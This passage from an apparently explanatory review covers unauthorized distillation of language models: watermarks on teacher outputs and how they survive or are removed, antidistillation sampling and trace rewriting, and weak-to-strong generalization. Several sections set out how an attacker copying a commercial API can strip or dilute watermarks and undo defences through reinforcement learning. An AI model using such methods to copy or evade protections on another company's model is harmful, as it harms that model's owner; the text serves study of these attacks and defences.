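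Conditional marks are better concealed but provide weaker evidence. On German–English translation, they gave a p-value below 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻¹³ for spelling marks, and more complicated rules weakened the evidence further. The method also needs more than half of the student's training data to carry the mark, whereas the lexical watermark worked with less than 10%. The method is useless if the attacker never releases the student for testing.

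A company might also use weak evidence to sue an innocent competitor, so He and colleagues suggest that judges require a p-value below 10⁻⁶. In their own tests with pretrained teachers and students of various designs, however, the reported p-values ranged only from below 10⁻³ to below 10⁻⁵. A court that applied their threshold could therefore fail to identify real copies.

### Whether marks survive distillation

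Newer watermarks work on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. In a common scheme, a secret key and the few preceding tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into a "green" list and a "red" one, and the model slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 500 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 16. A text with 560 green tokens is nearly four standard deviations above the expected number. Google DeepMind has built a different scheme, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini chatbots.

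A student can inherit such a mark because the bias is consistent, like the "not bad" error. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a student on 200,000 question-answer pairs from a watermarked model. When the green list depended only on the previous token, testing 10,000 tokens of the student's text for the mark gave a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸. With two previous tokens, they needed a million tokens to get 10⁻²³, and with three they could no longer detect the mark. Any particular sequence of three tokens is rare, so the student sees too few examples to learn the bias. The SynthID-Text watermark became undetectable when it depended on two previous tokens.

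Pan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can remove the marks, either from the training data or from the student's output. Removing them from the output improved the student's scores or kept them within 5% of their original level. Combining teachers, as Xu and colleagues did for accuracy, can also erase the marks, even if the attacker isn't trying to remove them. When two teachers used exactly opposite green lists, the p-value rose from 10⁻²⁸ to 0.28. With more teachers and random keys, detection kept getting harder while the student's quality stayed the same. Although each teacher's bias is consistent, biases with unrelated keys average out much as noise does.

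Research from 2026 is more favourable to watermarks, though with conditions. Because distillation dilutes an ordinary watermark, *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* uses a stand-in student to design one that is more likely to carry over. In *TextSeal*, all three watermarks tested carried over to students trained on reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer. The strongest test gave a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, but it is designed for open models, where the company can examine the student's own predictions. An attacker who sells the student as a black-box API would not allow that.

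*Watermark Basins* (2026) tests a suspected student using only the text it produces. The test still detects students after compression or further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a checker accepts. Further training on unmarked text hides the mark from this test, although traces remain in the weights. The test covers one domain at a time, so a low score on legal questions, for example, does not rule out that the student copied the teacher's answers to medical ones.

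### Reasoning traces that are bad to learn from

Reasoning traces are especially valuable to an attacker because they show a student how to reach an answer. Some companies hide the traces, but a company could alter them instead. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed choosing a trace's tokens so that it still leads the teacher to the right answer but makes a student trained on it perform worse.

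The company needs a stand-in for the unknown student, called a proxy, with weights *w*. It first computes *g*, the direction in which changing those weights would most increase the proxy's error on a task such as mathematics. It then makes a second copy of the proxy with weights *w* + ε*g*, where ε is tiny, so this copy is slightly worse at the task. For each possible next token *x*, it compares the two:

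Δ(*x*) = [log *p*(*x*; *w* + ε*g*) − log *p*(*x*; *w*)] / ε.

Δ is positive for tokens that the worse copy finds more likely. Training the proxy on such a token pushes it towards the worse copy. The teacher then picks its next token with probability proportional to

exp(log *p*_teacher(*x*)/τ + λΔ(*x*)),

where τ is the usual setting for randomness and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose τ is 1, the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the second token's λΔ is larger by 1. The odds of the second token rise by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, and its probability goes from 40% to 64%.

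Savani and colleagues defended a teacher with 7 billion weights against distillation into a student with 3 billion. Their defence used a proxy model from a different family than the student. It could push the student's accuracy below its level before distillation while the teacher still answered 70% of questions correctly. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy dropped to 20%.

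But customers get less accurate answers at the 70% setting than at a weaker one, where the same teacher scored 82%. The defence can also damage the text in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. In one example from a setting with 70.8% accuracy, the trace repeats the word "fiber" several times and offers to "provide XML-RPC requests" before the model solves a simple sum about paintings. A trace from ordinary random sampling at nearly the same accuracy is readable, though it mixes up two numbers. At 28% accuracy, much of the defended trace is gibberish. The service must also run the two copies of the proxy for every token it sends to any customer.

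*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls this kind of result "anti-distillation hacking", in which the final answer is still correct but the reasoning has become unnatural. Someone who pays for a model that explains its work gets a worse product even if the model's test score hasn't changed. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to reduce the damage by changing only a few influential parts of a reasoning trace, which should also make the defence harder for an attacker to notice.

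Rewriting the whole trace after the teacher has produced it may do less harm to the answers customers receive. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), rewritten traces reduced students' scores to about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, which is near the level of guessing. The teacher's accuracy rose by as much as 34.7%, while antidistillation sampling and another earlier method lowered it. Such a large rise is a reason for caution, because the rewriting may be helping with the answers as well as protecting them. Higher accuracy also doesn't show whether people find the rewritten reasoning useful.

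These results measure the student immediately after distillation, but an attacker would probably keep training it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student's handicap almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. The student also outperformed a model trained with reinforcement learning but no distillation, so even the spoiled traces had helped it.

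Only the highest strength did lasting harm, which Javaheri and colleagues attribute to the teacher having become very bad. They think even the 10% loss is probably more than a company would accept. Reinforcement learning corrects the student without relying on the teacher, so it can undo consistent errors that averaging would preserve. Javaheri and colleagues know of no earlier evaluation of a distillation defence that included reinforcement learning, so the results for trace rewriting may also overstate how much an attacker would lose.

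## Strong students taught by weaker models

When Xu and colleagues attacked their own BERT teachers, teacher and student were the same kind of network, and only the student had trained on the target domain. In a 2023 OpenAI experiment, by contrast, teacher and student worked on the same kind of text, but the student was a much stronger model. Apart from the small gains of self-distillation, any advantage the student had over its teacher therefore had to come from its size and what it had learned before it saw the teacher's answers.

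People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem by using a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. The paper is not about theft, but an attacker is in a similar position if the public model they start from is better than the service they copy.

### One teacher, one student and a ceiling

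All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and shared a general design and pretraining data. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, fine-tuned a small model on the correct labels of one half, and had it label the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels alone. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could score. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same three steps as the usual procedure in later work.

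The three scores give the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 50%. It is zero when the student matches its teacher and negative when the student does worse.

| Task | PGR with plain imitation | As the student grew |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, two possible answers each | above 20% even for very large gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | rose |
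| Chess puzzles, finding the best move | near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | fell |
| Reward modelling, predicting which of two chatbot replies a person prefers | usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | stayed low |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing, but most stayed well below the ceiling. Results were weakest for reward modelling, which was also the task closest to OpenAI's own work, since companies use reward models to train chatbots.

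In chess, learning from a weak teacher could make a model worse at solving puzzles. The larger models could solve some puzzles without any fine-tuning because the pretraining data included games by strong players. Some students of much weaker teachers surpassed their teachers but solved fewer puzzles than they had before fine-tuning. An attacker who compares the student only with the copied service would miss this decline, and should also test the original public model.

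In chess, Burns and colleagues had a small model teach a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, and the final student did better than one taught directly by the smallest model. The same method brought little improvement on the language tasks in early tests and none in reward modelling.

### What the student already knew

The researchers' explanation is that the weak teacher's labels only need to indicate which of the student's existing skills to use, not teach it a new one. A large model trained on millions of reviews can already distinguish praise from criticism, and a few thousand mediocre labels are enough to show that the task requires this distinction.

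Some direct evidence supports this. On seven of the language tasks, the largest models often did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier on correct labels to predict the answers from the large model's internal values, and it scored 72% on average. After the large model was fine-tuned on the weak teacher's labels, a new classifier trained the same way scored 78%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. Training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model, even though the model's own answers still contained many of the teacher's errors.

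The language results may be inflated, because the pretraining data probably contained questions much like those in the tests. An experiment with photographs avoids most of this problem. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that scored 56.6%. The students used DINO models, which had learned from images without category labels. One student scored 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, so it recovered about 42% of the gap between its teacher and its ceiling. The other recovered 58% of a smaller gap. A student can therefore beat its teacher even if its pretraining didn't include examples of the task with answers.

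### Performance gap recovered in the 2022 experiments

Xu and colleagues' local students closed about 62% of the gap between their teachers and the in-domain model on short film reviews (SST), 38% on financial texts (FST) and only 3% on legal translation. These shares are values of performance gap recovered (PGR), with the in-domain model as the ceiling. Teacher and student had the same architecture, so a student can recover a sizeable share of the gap without being a stronger model, if it trains on the right kind of text.

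The film reviews have the higher PGR but the smaller lead because the teacher was only 3.6 points below its ceiling there, compared with 22.8 points on the financial texts. PGR is also unstable when the gap is small. Calculated from the researchers' other set of runs, it is about 71% on the film reviews and 31% on the financial texts.

Calculating the performance gap recovered (PGR) for the commercial translation services would be misleading. On law, the student trained on Bing's output gained 1.2 of the 4.3 BLEU points between Bing and the in-domain model, which would suggest a PGR of 29%. But the student started from mBART, and the in-domain model didn't. PGR requires a ceiling model with the same pretraining as the student, which would probably score higher than the in-domain model.

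One possible cause of the low figure for translation is that the local translation students were ordinary Transformers without pretraining, while the sentiment students started from BERT. The translation students had no earlier knowledge of legal English for the teacher's answers to bring out. Task and pretraining changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The number of possible answers may also be a cause, since a student can't learn a legal term that its teacher never produces. Chess somewhat supports this explanation, because the student also has to pick from many answers, and recovery was worse than on the two-answer language tasks. But reward modelling has only two answers and did worst, so the number of answers can't be the whole explanation. BLEU and accuracy are also different scales, so 3% and 38% are only roughly comparable.

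### When correct neighbours outweigh wrong labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which a student trained to match its teacher's labels won't match the wrong ones too. The theory covers classification and relies on the idea of neighbours, which are examples that differ only by a small change, such as an image and a slightly altered copy, or a sentence and its paraphrase.

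The main condition is called expansion. Any small group of examples from one class must have a neighbourhood several times its own size within that class. In a formula, for every group *V* that makes up no more of the class than the teacher's mistakes do,

P(N(*V*)) ≥ min{*c* · P(*V*), 1},

where P(*V*) is the group's share of the class, N(*V*) is the set of its neighbours and *c* is the expansion factor. A second condition, separation, requires that few examples have near neighbours in a different class. The student must also give an example and its slightly altered versions the same answer, which Wei and colleagues encourage with an extra penalty during training.

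Suppose the teacher mislabels 20% of the texts in each class and *c* is 5. Consider a group of mislabelled texts that makes up 6% of the class. Its neighbourhood covers at least five times as much, or 30% of the class. The teacher mislabels only 20%, so correctly labelled neighbours make up at least 10% of the class. A student that repeats the teacher's error on the group must, to be consistent, give the same wrong answer to those neighbours. It would then match the teacher on the 6% but contradict it on at least 10%. A student that labels both the group and those neighbours correctly contradicts the teacher on only the 6%, so it imitates the teacher more closely than one that repeats the error.

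The argument stops working when the group is 5% of the class or less, since the neighbourhood may then contain no more correct labels than the group has wrong ones. The student may therefore keep errors on up to 5% of the texts. It may also make new errors on up to another 5%, so the guaranteed error is 10%, half the teacher's. The general result is

student's error ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) × teacher's error + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × μ,

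where μ limits the share of examples that lie close to another class. If μ is 1% in the example, the limit rises from 10% to 12.5%.

Unlike the domain-adaptation bounds that Xu and colleagues cite, this one can guarantee that the student beats the teacher. The guarantee requires *c* above 3, because at 3 the first fraction equals 1. It also requires the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of each class. The BERT teacher was wrong on 25% of the financial texts overall, but if it leaned towards "positive", it could easily have been wrong on more than a third of the negative ones. Xu and colleagues describe only ordinary imitation, without a penalty for inconsistent answers, so the theorem doesn't cover their students directly.

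### Correcting labels and extending them

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relaxed the demand for consistency, requiring only that the student give most texts the same answer it gives most of their neighbours. They also distinguished two benefits. In label correction, the student is right on texts the teacher labelled wrongly. In coverage expansion, it is right on texts for which the teacher gave no usable label.

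For label correction, they measure how well the correctly labelled texts of a class connect to the mislabelled ones. For every sufficiently large group *U* of correctly labelled texts that the student could get right,

P(N(*U*) | wrong labels) > *c* · P(*U* | correct labels).

If *U* contains a certain share of the correctly labelled texts, its neighbours must include at least *c* times that share of the mislabelled ones, where *c* can be below 1.

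A short calculation shows how that helps. Let the teacher mislabel a share α of a class, and let a fully consistent student be right on a share *g* of the correctly labelled texts. The neighbours of those texts get the same, correct answer, so the student is also right on at least a share *cg* of the mislabelled texts. Its error is therefore at most

(1 − α)(1 − *g*) + α(1 − *cg*).

The first part is the student's new errors, and the second is the teacher's errors that the student did not correct. With α = 0.2, *g* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.8, the limit is 8.8%, less than half the teacher's 20%. If *c* is 0.1, the limit is 22.1%, and the student may do worse than its teacher.

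Coverage expansion works the same way. If enough of an unlabelled text's neighbours have correct labels, a student that answers consistently across neighbours extends the correct label to that text. Lang and colleagues also prove a bound for this case.

### Financial sentences

In a hypothetical example, a teacher model trained on film reviews labels 500 financial sentences. Its label is always right when a sentence contains an everyday word such as "disappointing" or "pleasing", but otherwise it has to rely on accounting terms. The student gives all sentences about the same accounting event the same label, whichever one the teacher gave most of them.

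| Sentences | Number | Teacher right | Student right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday words, no accounting terms | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Impairment charges (bad news), 30 with an everyday word | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Waived loan conditions (bad news), none with an everyday word | 100 | 50 | 0 or 100 |
| Falling debt (good news), 20 with an everyday word | 100 | 20 | 0 |

The teacher model hasn't learned the word "impairment". It labels 30 of the 100 sentences correctly using other clues. The remaining 70 have no other clues, so it guesses and gets 35 right, which brings the total to 65 correct labels. From these labels, the student learns that impairments are bad news and corrects all 35 errors.

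The student can also learn this if the attacker throws away the 70 uncertain labels. The remaining 30 sentences pair "impairment" with a correct label, and the student can extend that label to the rest, which is called coverage expansion. The risk is that the student relies only on the word "disappointing" in those 30 sentences, learns nothing about impairments, and is no use on the other 70.

The teacher's labels for sentences about waived loan conditions are guesses, and about half are right. Since the student gives all 100 sentences the same answer, whether it gets them all right or all wrong is a matter of chance. No number of extra queries reliably solves this, because the teacher's answers on these sentences contain no information about the truth.

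The teacher has learned to treat "fell" as negative, so it mislabels 80 of the sentences about debt in the same way. The student learns the wrong label because it is the more common one, and applies it even to the 20 sentences the teacher labeled correctly. As a result, it scores worse than the teacher on these sentences.

The student repairs the teacher's errors if *b* + (1 − *b*)*r* is above one half, where *b* is the share of sentences with an everyday word and *r* is the teacher's accuracy on the others. If the teacher guesses on those others, *r* is 0.5 and any share of sentences with an everyday word is sufficient, given enough queries. If it is consistently wrong on them, *r* is 0 and more than half of the sentences must contain an everyday word. On average, the student in the table gets 350 sentences right and the teacher 335.

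Better pretraining can change the outcome by changing which sentences the student groups together. Suppose the teacher labelled only 20 of 100 sentences about falling debt correctly, but 170 of 200 about falling costs and falling default rates. A stronger student might group all three because they describe a burden getting lighter. In the combined group, 190 of 300 labels are correct, so the student now gets the debt sentences right. If it grouped falling debt with falling profit instead, the added labels would reinforce the teacher's mistake.

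### A test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested their theory with a teacher cruder than any commercial service. It labelled a film review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier that used SentenceBERT, a publicly available neural network that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The errors below are the worst from five training runs.

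| Reviews | Measured *c* | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's error where the teacher gave no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made slightly more mistakes than the teacher on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference, with upper bounds on error of 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones. The student also did far better than guessing on reviews that contained neither word, although it had not trained on any.

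The result depended on the choice of student. A classifier that only counts words could copy this teacher exactly by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible". It would repeat every error and have no basis for classifying reviews that contained neither word. SentenceBERT's pretraining made it hard to copy the teacher this way, because its embeddings reflect the meaning of the whole review.

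The test covers only one dataset and one pair of words. Lang and colleagues measured expansion by generating paraphrases and searching for the least favourable group of texts, and they acknowledge that their search may miss it. The same check is hard to make in an attack on a commercial service because it requires knowing which of the service's labels are wrong.

### Whether a larger student learns the errors too

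A sufficiently large network can memorise exceptions. It could learn that impairments are bad news except in the 35 sentences that the teacher mislabelled, and it would then repeat those errors instead of correcting them. Burns and colleagues accept this in principle, writing that with unlimited training data, plain imitation should produce a perfect copy of the teacher and a PGR of zero.

The students in these experiments showed early signs of learning their teachers' errors. In reward modelling, when the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. It had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning the teacher's errors as a general pattern rather than memorising them through repetition. Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is 80%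 accurate and the student agrees with it on 90% of texts, they must make the same errors on at least 10% of texts.

Yet larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students did. Both findings can hold if a large student starts closer to the correct answers, because it can then lose more accuracy during training and still finish with fewer of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues also found in early experiments that students improved more when the teacher's errors were hard to imitate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats the warning that a strong model may adopt errors that are easy to learn. It adds that a teacher's harmful behaviour could carry over in the same way, but did not test this.

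Stopping training early limits the damage, if one knows when to stop. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy peaked raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 points over stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels on held-out texts. The researchers call the first rule cheating because it uses the correct answers to the test. An attacker without human labels can use only the second rule, although a small labelled sample could roughly indicate when to stop.

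Burns and colleagues tried to restrain the network by penalizing large weights more strongly, randomly switching off parts of it during training, and limiting how far fine-tuning could change it. None of these ordinary methods brought a significant improvement, though the researchers did not tune all of them carefully.

### Letting the student disagree

A change to the loss worked better. The confidence loss rewards the student for sticking to its own answer as well as for matching the teacher's:

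L = (1 − α) CE(*s*, *t*) + α CE(*s*, *ŝ*).

CE is cross-entropy, *s* is the student's score for "positive", *t* is the teacher's, and *ŝ* is the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. During the first fifth of training, the weight α (unrelated to the error rate above) rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

The student is in effect trained towards the mixture (1 − α)*t* + α*ŝ*, where *t* is the teacher's score and *ŝ* is the student's own prediction converted to 0 or 1. Suppose the teacher gives a sentence about falling debt a score of 0.3 for "positive", while the student leans towards "positive". Plain imitation would pull the student to 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer. The same rule can also preserve the student's answer when it is wrong.

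The method therefore suits students that are usually right when they disagree with the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced overfitting, so stopping training at the best moment added only about 5 points instead of 15. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain imitation. EleutherAI, a research group, tested several alternatives and found that only a version of this loss showed possible signs of improving results consistently.

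The method is harder to use when the share of positive examples in the target domain is unknown. Burns and colleagues set the cut-off for rounding so that half of each batch counted as positive, which matched their balanced datasets. About 69% of the financial sentences are probably positive. An attacker would have to estimate that share from the teacher's answers, and a teacher that misclassifies falling debt as bad news would make the estimate too low.

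Unlabelled texts can also help. Before training the reward models, the researchers trained the student to predict the words of the conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. An attacker already has the target texts and could do the same without extra queries or labels.

### What later work has added

The models in OpenAI's experiment are now old, but later research has mostly supported its central finding and clarified when it holds. Much of this research uses simplified networks whose errors researchers can calculate exactly. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks in which the width of a layer determines the model's strength. In the best case, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so a tenfold drop in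 the teacher's error produces a hundredfold drop in the student's. That result depends on a very regular target function and a suitable stopping time. Under other conditions, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a related setting, a student can sometimes improve with more data at the best possible rate even if its teacher doesn't improve at all. Both results are about simplified networks that predict numbers, so neither can be used to forecast how well a language model will do when it copies an API.

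*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) is closer to the 2022 experiments, in which student and teacher had equal capacity. Earlier theories gave the student more capacity, more regularisation or early stopping. This one uses none of these and relies instead on the limited number of labelled examples. In linear regression, a student that sees *m* examples and picks the smallest weights that fit them can adjust its weights in only *m* directions. If the model has more than *m* weights, the student usually cannot copy the teacher exactly, errors included. With as many independent examples as weights, it could copy the teacher exactly, just as Tramèr and colleagues recovered a simple model from its answers. A limited query budget may therefore keep a student from copying some of its teacher's mistakes, although nobody has shown that this is what helped the BERT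 students.

An attacker could also train the student on only the labels most likely to be correct, but has little information for identifying them. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict whether each of the teacher's labels is correct and keeps only the ones most likely to be. This requires some correctly labelled examples and the teacher's internal values, which a black-box API hides. Burns and colleagues had earlier tried filtering by the teacher's confidence alone, which many APIs reveal. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at 70% to 80%, roughly the BERT teacher's accuracy on financial texts.

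A few correct labels may also be more useful than many weak ones. To choose between them, *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes dividing the error of a strong model fine-tuned only on the available correct labels by the error of the student taught by the weak model. If the ratio is below 1, the correct labels alone are the better choice. Xu and colleagues' student was wrong on 16.4% of the financial texts, and they had 159 labelled sentences set aside for development. If a BERT model fine-tuned on just those sentences had been wrong on 12%, the ratio would have been 0.73, and the attacker would have done better without the teacher.

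## Text classifiers trained on labels from large language models

A large language model can sort texts into categories without being trained for the task. The user writes a prompt, an instruction that may include a few solved examples, and the model replies with a category name. An attacker can label thousands of texts this way and train a small classifier on the replies. This student usually has a small fraction of its teacher's weights, whereas OpenAI's experiments paired strong students with weak teachers. The smaller model can still outperform its teacher because it trains on thousands of texts from one task, while the teacher has only the prompt.

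### GPT-3 as a labeller

In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, to produce training data for student models on nine tasks. In six tasks GPT-3 chose a category, such as the sentiment of a short film review (SST-2) or the topic of a news article. In the other three it wrote summaries or questions. Each classification prompt contained two to eight human-labelled examples, followed by the text to label. The students were RoBERTa for the classification tasks and PEGASUS, a public summarisation model, for the writing tasks. They trained on at most 5,120 texts per task.

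At OpenAI's price, labeling a text of *T* tokens with *n* examples of similar length in the prompt cost about *T* × (*n* + 1) × $0.00004. A film review of 19.3 tokens with two examples therefore cost $0.0023 to label, compared with $0.11 for a human label.

Wang and colleagues report that using GPT-3 labels instead of human ones cut the cost of training an equally good student by 50% to 96%. The saving was largest on SST-2, where $1.10 spent on GPT-3 labels did as much as $27.50 spent on human labels. Those sums would buy about 475 GPT-3 labels, with two examples per prompt, and 250 human labels, so a GPT-3 label was worth roughly half a human one at about a fiftieth of the price. On Gigaword, a headline-writing task, $4.40 replaced $70.40, and on the other tasks the saving was 50% to 75%. The savings held only for small budgets, and with enough money, human labels produced better students.

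Wang and colleagues also write that students trained on enough of GPT-3's labels outperformed GPT-3. They show this only in charts, with no table of scores for each task, so the paper is better evidence that students can outperform their teacher than of how often or by how much. They explain the result with the theorem by Wei and colleagues about students that correct their teacher's labels, but they assume the theorem's conditions hold without testing them.

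### How much depends on the prompt

In *ZeroGen* (2022), Ye, Gao and colleagues had the teacher write the training texts as well. They picked a category at random, gave GPT-2 a prompt such as "The movie review in positive sentiment is:" and collected the reviews it wrote. They trained the student on 200,000 such examples and compared it with GPT-2 itself, prompted to classify real texts. An attacker using this method needs no real film reviews, labelled or unlabelled.

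The main student, DistilBERT, has 66 million weights and beat its teacher in 15 of 18 comparisons across six datasets and three teachers, each a different size of GPT-2. It lost to the two larger teachers on SST-2 and to the smallest on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A simpler student with about 7 million weights beat the largest teacher, GPT2-XL, on only three of the six datasets.

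Some of the students' leads over their teachers come from differences in how the two models answer. On SQuAD, which asks questions about a paragraph, the student, DistilBERT, gave the exact answer 25.5% of the time, and the teacher, GPT2-XL, did so 4.6% of the time. DistilBERT only had to mark where the answer starts and ends in the paragraph, whereas GPT2-XL could write anything.

In sentiment classification, how far the student beat its teacher depended mostly on the prompt. The table compares GPT2-XL with its DistilBERT student, this time trained on 100,000 generated examples, on long (IMDb) and short (SST-2) film reviews.

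| Prompt | IMDb: teacher | IMDb: student | SST-2: teacher | SST-2: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Task: Write a review for a good movie" | 54.2% | 83.4% | 53.5% | 78.9% |
| "The positive movie review is" | 67.6% | 77.4% | 72.4% | 77.1% |
| "The movie review in positive sentiment is" | 80.6% | 81.8% | 89.2% | 86.2% |

On SST-2, the student leads by 25 points with the first prompt and trails by 3 with the last. The teacher's score varies by 36 points across the prompts, and the student's by 9. One likely reason is that Ye and colleagues generated equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the student learned to predict both. A prompted model may give the same answer for nearly every text, which scores about 50% on a balanced test.

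A student's 25-point lead over a badly prompted teacher is weak evidence of what the teacher can do. But finding the best prompt requires labelled texts, and someone who has none could easily pick a bad prompt, so the student is the safer choice for them.

The problem persisted with a larger teacher, OPT, which has 175 billion weights. On IMDb, OPT scored 63.2% with the prompt that had worked best for GPT2-XL, and its student scored 80.0%. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the student scored 53.0%, below OPT's 54.5%.

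Generated examples are also often wrong. *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) found that the student's performance fell quickly after several passes through the data, as the student began to learn the errors. The paper's remedy is to give doubtful examples less weight.

### One broad question or many narrow ones

*Language Models in the Loop* (Smith, Fries and colleagues, 2022) reports as its main result an average improvement of 20.2 percentage points over prompting the model directly. The figure comes from comparing two students, one trained on the model's answers to a single broad question and the other on its answers to many narrow questions. An appendix compares the model itself with the first student.

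The main teacher was T0++, a public model with 11 billion weights, and the students were RoBERTa models. The table gives accuracy for the YouTube comments and F1 for the other two tasks. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are spam with the share of spam that the model flags. F1 is more informative than accuracy when one category is rare.

| Task | T0++, one question | Student, same question | Student, many questions |
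|---|---|---|---|
| Spam among YouTube comments | 55.6 | 58.7 | 92.0 |
| Spam among text messages | 34.0 | 83.2 | 91.8 |
| Whether two people are married | 63.0 | 41.5 | 62.9 |

The student trained on answers to one question did much better than T0++ at classifying text messages. On the marriage task it lost to T0++ by 21.5 points, but its six training runs varied so much (a standard error of 13.1) that the loss is uncertain. Smith and colleagues also tested three versions of GPT-3. Over all twelve pairings of model and task, the student beat its teacher in nine, lost in two and tied in one, where both scored zero, so the improvement was less consistent than they describe.

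The narrow questions added human knowledge, because Smith and colleagues translated them from rules that people had written after studying the texts and a small labelled sample. For YouTube, one question was whether the comment asks the reader to do something. A statistical method then estimated how reliable each question was and merged the answers into one soft label. The 36-point lead over T0++ on YouTube therefore came from both the model's answers and the rule writers' understanding of spam.

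A student can't correct a teacher's misplaced decision boundary. Curie, a version of GPT-3, was so unlikely to answer "yes" to the narrow questions about text messages that the student trained on its labels had an F1 of zero. The student still classified 86.6% of the messages correctly, because only about 13% were spam.

Smith and colleagues corrected for this by asking the same questions about empty inputs such as "N/A". Suppose the model gives "no" a score of 0.8 and "yes" 0.2 for an empty input. If a real message gets 0.7 and 0.3, dividing by the empty-input scores gives 0.875 for "no" and 1.5 for "yes", so the answer becomes "yes". The correction raised the F1 of Curie's student from 0 to 65.7, but it is unreliable and lowered the accuracy of T0++'s YouTube student from 95.4% to 92.0%. Anyone who prompts the teacher directly can use the same correction, so a fair comparison should apply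 it to the teacher too.

### Reasons as well as labels

In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh, Li and colleagues had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, explain each answer. The students were versions of T5, a public model, and learned to give the label and to write the explanation as two separate tasks. The loss was the error on the label plus λ times the error on the explanation, where λ sets the weight of the explanation task. Once trained, the student could give the label without writing an explanation.

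The best-known result from Hsieh and colleagues is that a student with 770 million weights beat PaLM on ANLI, a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another. That student trained on human labels as well as PaLM's explanations, which an attacker without labels could not do. When they used only unlabelled texts and PaLM's answers, students beat PaLM on three of four datasets, but on ANLI and a set of common-sense questions the student needed 11 billion weights to do so. The fourth dataset was SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, where even the student with 11 billion weights did worse than PaLM. It had only 800 problems to learn from, and it caught up with PaLM after they added 2,305 similar unlabelled ones.

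The explanations helped even when students were trained on human labels. On ANLI, a T5 with 220 million weights scored 43.6% with human labels alone and 49.6% with PaLM's explanations added. Explanations from a teacher with 20 billion weights gave 48.2%, so a teacher smaller than PaLM provided most of the benefit. Training the student to write the explanation and label as one string gave 43.5%, no better than training on labels alone.

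### When the teacher has trained for the task

If small students beat their teachers because the teachers were only prompted, the advantage should disappear once the teacher is fine-tuned for the task. In *Distill or Annotate?*, Kang, Xu and Ritter (2023) fine-tuned a teacher, a T5 with 11 billion weights, on 5,000 human-labelled examples. They then trained a student, a T5 with 60 million weights, on the teacher's soft labels for 100,000 further texts. The student scored 1.0 to 10.7 points below its teacher on all six tasks.

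More texts alone did not help either. When the teacher and student were both T5 models with 60 million weights, the student learned from another 100,000 texts but beat the teacher on only one task, by 0.4 points. The tasks differ from those of Hsieh and colleagues, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that small students beat their teachers mainly because the teachers lack training.

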